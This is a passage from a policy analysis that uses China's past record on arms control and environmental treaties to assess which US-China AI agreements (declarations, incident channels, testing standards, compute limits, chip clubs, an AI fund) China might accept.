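One rough measure is the time between the opening of an agreement and China's first formal step into it.

| Agreement | Opened or adopted | China signed or joined | Delay | Delay before ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1 July 1968 | 9 March 1992 | 23 years 8 months | Same step |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 April 1972 | 15 Nov 1984 | 12 years 7 months | Same step |
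| Montreal Protocol | 16 Sept 1987 | 14 June 1991 | 3 years 9 months | Same step |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 Jan 1993 | 13 Jan 1993 | None | 4 years 3 months |
| Test ban | 24 Sept 1996 | 24 Sept 1996 | None | Not ratified after 30 years |
| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 22 April 2016 | None | 4 months |
| Kigali Amendment | 15 Oct 2016 | 17 June 2021 | 4 years 8 months | Same step |

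The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the day the NPT opened for signature. UNRCPD, a United Nations disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific, gives China's exact dates for the Biological Weapons Convention and the test ban.

The delays shrank mainly because China entered the negotiations earlier. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford University's CISAC, the test ban talks were the first important negotiations on a multilateral disarmament treaty that China attended from beginning to end. A government that has bargained over a treaty for two years has little left to decide when it opens for signature. China would take part in any serious AI negotiation, so a delay of decades is unlikely. But taking part would not guarantee that China joins, since it helped draft the Hague code on missiles and never subscribed to it.

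China signed the chemical, test ban and climate agreements on the day each opened for signature. If its chance of doing so were only 37 per cent, it would still sign three in a row about one time in twenty. If the landmine ban, the nuclear weapons ban and the Hague code are included, China's record falls to three out of six, and there is no neutral rule for deciding which agreements to count. The cases are also not independent, because China joined the ozone treaty and the NPT and signed the chemical and test bans in little more than five years, while much the same leaders were repairing the country's damaged reputation.

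### The conditions that recur

Existing members could not keep China out of the universal treaties, but the missile regime's members could and did exclude it. The universal treaties also usually gave China a status it valued, as a nuclear power under the NPT or as a developing country under the ozone and climate treaties. *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack 2022) finds that China wants equal standing with the United States and will not accept constraints on its weapons unless Washington accepts similar ones.

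Having a share in writing the rules helped bring China into treaties but was not essential, since it accepted the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, which others had written. Meier and Staack say China prefers binding agreements between governments, with verification that intrudes as little as possible. Still, the hundreds of inspections at its chemical plants show that it can tolerate considerable intrusion. In the chemical weapons and test ban talks, China worked hardest to limit what an accusing state could do, through managed access and the 30-vote rule.

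Money or technology mattered most where compliance was expensive, as with CFCs. The consequences of holding out mattered when China was the only country still doing so, as with nuclear testing in 1996. Meier and Staack describe a later example from the NPT review conference of August 2022. China had objected to wording on openness about nuclear arsenals, but dropped the objection on the second-to-last day to make a final document possible. Russia then blocked the document. At the same conference, China successfully resisted a moratorium on producing material for warheads, which could have limited its nuclear build-up.

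All six conditions can fail if a rule would lock China into an inferior position. This is China's main objection to nuclear ceilings. China may also resist limits on technology in which it is ahead. Meier and Staack think it is unlikely to discuss limits on hypersonic weapons because it leads the United States in them.

### What others have concluded from the record

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which McGuire wrote before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, is the fullest published argument about what China's arms control record implies for AI, and its conclusion is sceptical. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, keeps its commitments poorly and would treat any limit on its AI as arms control. He cites Chinese military strategists who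 describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think concessions to Washington hastened the Soviet Union's decline.

The history supports McGuire more on China's reluctance than on its compliance, which has varied widely. Chinese firms kept selling missile parts despite their government's pledges, but China has let in chemical weapons inspectors since 1997.

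McGuire also thinks Chinese leaders lack a formative scare like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Within nine months of that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. But China had a nuclear crisis of its own in 1969, when Soviet officials hinted at striking its nuclear sites, and no arms control agreement followed. It later joined the main treaties of the 1990s without such a scare to prompt it.

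He proposes tightening export controls until the American lead in AI grows from eight months to 18 or 24, and then negotiating. But Medeiros found that American pressure achieved much less on missile exports than on nuclear exports. China has responded to a wide gap in nuclear weapons by building more of them, so a wider gap in AI could make it less willing to accept limits.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to welcome AI limits and then break them. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party ignored them at home, and that any general slowdown would help the country that is behind. China has not proposed such limits, which fits McGuire's account better than theirs. Their historical examples of cheating are interwar Germany and the Soviet Union, and their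 evidence on China comes mainly from trade. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote their section on the state of AI. That section includes much of their argument that nobody could verify an agreement.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking without signing anything. It points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan abandoned in 1934 after the other signatories had spent years designing ships to fit its limits, and to the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme. Neither example involves China, but the second is relevant because the dispute over China's own compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted for decades without inspectors to settle it.

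Some supporters of engagement point to the older treaties. China-US Focus' *The Imperative of a US-China Accord on AI* (2023) uses the NPT as a precedent, Araya and He draw on arms control for rules on military AI, and Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says the nuclear analogy "has some merit". The more detailed proposals of 2026 mostly avoid the analogy. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two share what they learn. He treats binding agreements as a bonus.

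MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want technical exchange without a treaty. Their model is the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that each government had already decided to keep humans in charge of those weapons, so the two negotiated only when and how to say so. Such a statement is easy to agree on and keep, but it changes little.

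A third argument for engagement relies on what Chinese leaders say. MIRI, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, collects such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". These statements are weak evidence by themselves, because China has called for the abolition of nuclear weapons since 1964 without accepting a limit on its own arsenal.

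Meier and Staack use the arms control record to make a better argument for engagement. They advise governments to start with issues on which China's own aims conflict, keep the talks separate from other disputes, and bring Chinese specialists into small technical groups. The nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s worked roughly this way until the spying allegations ended them.

### Five possible rules

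The entries below are inferences from the earlier cases. "Training compute" means the computing power a developer uses to train a model.

| Condition | Declaration of principles | Incident channel | Shared testing standards | Inspected limit on training compute | Supplier club for chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Yes | Two countries only | Depends on who runs them | Yes, since it needs China | No |
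| Recognised status | Yes | Yes, as Washington's equal | Partly | Only with equal ceilings | No |
| Share in writing the rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Tolerable inspection | None needed | None needed | Yes for methods, doubtful for models | Doubtful | Not the main issue |
| Money or technology | Little needed | Little needed | Testing knowledge | None on offer | Club withholds it |
| Cost of being the last holdout | Moderate | Low | Low | High only if Washington joins | None |
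| Likely response | Accept | Accept on narrow terms | Exchange methods, resist outside tests | Refuse a freeze, perhaps discuss an equal ceiling | Oppose and retaliate |

The safest prediction is that China will endorse a declaration of principles, because it has endorsed several already. The prediction is less safe for more specific texts, since China declined the more detailed statements on dangerous models and military AI. The forum also matters, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the US and Chinese governments disagree about the role of the United Nations, which China favours. A two-country text is also possible, because President Donald Trump announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting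 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

China has agreed to an AI incident channel with the United States, but it may not work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government must first require its companies to report serious incidents. The two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' backing yields "a channel rather than a process". China's 1984 nuclear export pledge had the same weakness. Beijing also broke off arms control talks in 1999 and 2024 over other disputes, so it could stop using the channel in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

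The laboratory exchanges are the closest precedent for **shared testing standards**. Scientists from both countries have also met unofficially, and they issued a statement from Beijing naming "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without permission or deceiving regulators (*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). Sheehan admits that a test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability, but he would still share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

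China would probably resist a standard that discouraged developers from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open in this way, and that China uses them to win users abroad. It would see such a standard as an attempt to hold back its companies.

**Inspected limit on training compute.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training. China's answer would depend on how the limit worked. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. If both countries froze production at those levels, the United States would keep a fiftyfold advantage, and the ratio would be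 the same if both cut production by half. A freeze would invite the reply China gave about nuclear disarmament talks in February 2026, when a spokesman said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join at this stage (The Star, *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*, 2026).

The same ceiling on every training run, by contrast, would first constrain the country with the larger runs, giving China a reason to sign and Washington a reason to refuse. It would still need inspectors in data centres, both in China and elsewhere. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. *Local detours on A Narrow Path*, a review of another ambitious treaty proposal, argues that the proposal relies on unrealistic assumptions about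 how a one-party state works.

**Supplier club for chips.** China would be the club's main target, so hardly any of the conditions hold. It would probably denounce the club, build its own chips and retaliate using its control of minerals. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in November 2026. A club for AI models might interest China more. Asia Society cites public reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on its own advanced models. In that club China would be a supplier with a vote, which is closer to its position in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

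### Where AI differs from the older cases

China joined the nuclear and ozone treaties late, but it is now one of the two leading AI developers, and no limit on the most powerful systems would work without it. It therefore has more leverage to hold out for better terms than it had over nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of security agreements, suggests permanent seats or extra votes for the countries that lead in AI. This would satisfy China's wish for status but conflict with its claim to speak for developing countries, a contradiction it also accepted in the NPT.

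Private companies hold most AI technology, and companies also caused the worst known failures to control CFC-11. AI rules may be easier to enforce in some ways, because large developers are easier to find than small foam makers, and Sheehan describes a Chinese system that already requires companies to register and test their models. But regulators built that system first to control information online, and a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

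American backing matters more than either of these. China stayed in the Paris Agreement, which lets countries set their own targets, after the United States left. But like the United States, it has not ratified the test ban, which would restrain its weapons. By that pattern, China might keep to AI principles that Washington abandoned, but would not accept a compute limit that Washington refused. Isolation also can't put much pressure on Beijing while the United States stays out too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

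Even if both governments wanted an agreement, it could fail because compliance is hard to verify. *Governing dual-use technologies* lists on-site inspections, access to code and data centres, and chips that would alert an international authority to forbidden use. No rival powers are known to have tried such a system on each other's AI. Outsiders could detect illegal CFC-11 and most nuclear explosions from a distance, but a data centre's electricity use and heat may reveal its size without showing what its chips are computing.

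Dodge and Hochberg conclude that with AI, inspectors have nothing to count. But they also want the US government to control chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, which assumes that governments can trace at least some of these. Their own examples of smuggling and rented chips suggest that the tracing would be incomplete.

### A Multilateral Fund for AI

The ozone fund brought China into a treaty that threatened its industries, so a similar fund for AI is an obvious idea, though none of the works discussed here contains a developed proposal for one. Such a fund could pay for safety tests, secure data centres and the equipment inspectors would need. That might be enough to bring most developing countries into an agreement, but China would lose far more than the fund covered if it accepted a limit on its most advanced models.

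China most wants advanced chips. Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about much else, but all reject trading chips for promises on safety, with good reason. The ozone fund paid factories to replace the chemicals they were giving up, whereas chips would increase the capability a limit was meant to hold down. The satellite launches that Washington offered in return for missile restraint had the same flaw.

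Help with cyber defence would be less risky. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic said its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, and it gave selected organisations access to the model to protect their systems. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, no Chinese institution was included, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A fund could instead pay a trusted third party to look for flaws in hospital or power company software in any member country, without handing over the model. But attackers could use the same flaws, and Triolo calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington.

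Paying companies for restraint would also need careful design. If a fund paid them for each training run they gave up, they could claim money for runs they had never planned, much as some factories exploited the carbon credits for destroying HFC-23.

Countries would also have to agree on who would pay for an AI fund. The ozone fund's donors follow the scale for United Nations dues, under which China now pays about 20 per cent and the United States 22 per cent. If every country contributed to a $600 million fund on that scale, China would owe about $120 million and the United States $132 million. China would probably claim a developing country's exemption, as it does on climate finance, and Congress would be unlikely to pay for a fund that helped a Chinese competitor. AI companies could contribute through a levy on large data centres, but the two governments would have to impose it, and Trump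 wants more data centres built in the United States.
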